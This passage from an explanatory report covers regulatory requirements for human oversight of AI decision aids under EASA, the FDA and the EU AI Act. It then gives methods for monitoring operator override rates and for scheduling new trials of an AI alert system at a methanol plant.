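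EASA's 2024 concept paper bases its requirements for explanations on how much the AI changes the user's work. An improved traffic display that leaves the pilot's job unchanged needs no special explanation, but an assistant that recommends where to divert does. The user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the advice is appropriate. Explanations should be brief when time is limited, with more detail on request, and the developer has to ensure they are valid. Users also need procedures for when the system is operating outside its intended conditions or its confidence is low.

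For flight decks, EASA builds on an existing certification rule about managing crew errors, and manufacturers can use simulator evaluations with pilots as evidence that they meet it. For air traffic control, EU rules require a safety assessment of changes that affect people, but EASA notes that they contain no human-factors requirements for equipment design.

EASA (2026) invited comments on the next issue of the concept paper until 12 August. It has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) wrote that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal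 operations.

The FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), calls for testing the final design in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. The FDA sets no general pass rate, but the manufacturer has to investigate each mistake and near miss on critical tasks and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. US law excludes some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so a hospital may use an AI aid that never had to undergo such a test.

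Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 9 requires testing against measures and thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't specify a trial with the people who will use the system.

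Developers may need to do more about automation bias than put a warning in the manual, since a warning alone did little in the Berlin life-support experiments. Bye asks when a company can claim to have achieved human oversight, and whether oversight is possible without insight. A trial with seeded errors would at least show whether operators can use their power to override bad advice.

The high-risk duties have been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's entry for critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't mention chemical plants, so the methanol system might count as high-risk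 only if it were a safety component of regulated equipment.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the system is live, engineers should compare the number of alerts with the number in shadow mode. A rise may come from a failing sensor, a change in the process or a model that no longer fits the plant. A fall may mean that the detector has started to miss faults.

Override rates are harder to interpret. If operators act on a share H of true alerts and a share F of false ones, then

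override rate = PPV × (1 − H) + (1 − PPV) × (1 − F)

Suppose that at launch half of the alerts are true, and operators act on 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, so they override 45% of all alerts. A year later, the override rate has fallen to 27.5%. The detector may have improved, because the rate would be 27.5% if 75% of alerts were now true (a PPV of 75%) and operators behaved as before. But operators may instead have stopped checking. If half of the alerts are still true and operators now act on 95% of true alerts and 50% of false ones, the override rate is also 27.5%.

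Engineers can distinguish these cases by checking afterwards whether each alert was true, then calculating override rates and response times separately for true and false alerts. They also need to search plant records for faults that raised no alert.

Live data accumulate slowly. At about seven false alerts a month, the tank detector would take more than a year to match the 96 wrong recommendations in the simulator trial. Plants can gather more data by seeding errors into regular simulator training. The NRC expects plants to track performance and detect any decline before it affects safety, and it gives periodic simulator training as one way to do this. It does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Bye tentatively suggests keeping operators active by giving them good and bad advice in random order, though he admits the idea may be too wild. Deliberately giving bad advice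 would be dangerous in a live plant, but it could work well in training.

Model updates don't all need the same test. Under NUREG-0711, changes to a plant call for a new validation if they alter operators' tasks or workload, or affect other displays and procedures in ways that could harm performance. A model update could do any of these without changing the screen, for example by doubling the number of alerts. For AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on planned model changes and the tests for each.

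For the methanol console, the company could use these triggers:

| Event | First response | When to run a new trial with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts exceed the agreed limit for two weeks | Look for a faulty sensor or a change in the process | If engineers can't bring the number down |
| Operators act on more than 10% of false alerts over three months | Review the cases with the crews | If seeded errors in training show the same problem |
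| A crew takes more than four minutes to act on a true nitrogen alert | Investigate immediately | If the display, rationale or procedure contributed |
| Engineers change the model, threshold or rationales | Compare the old and new versions on stored data and in shadow mode | If the errors, workload or required actions change noticeably |
| The plant changes its staffing or adds another alarm system | Repeat the task analysis | If operators have less time or a different person has to check the alert |

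The shift supervisor should have the authority to switch off the AI alerts immediately if they seem to be misleading the crew. The fixed low-pressure alarm should keep working when the alerts are off, and crews should practise working without the AI.
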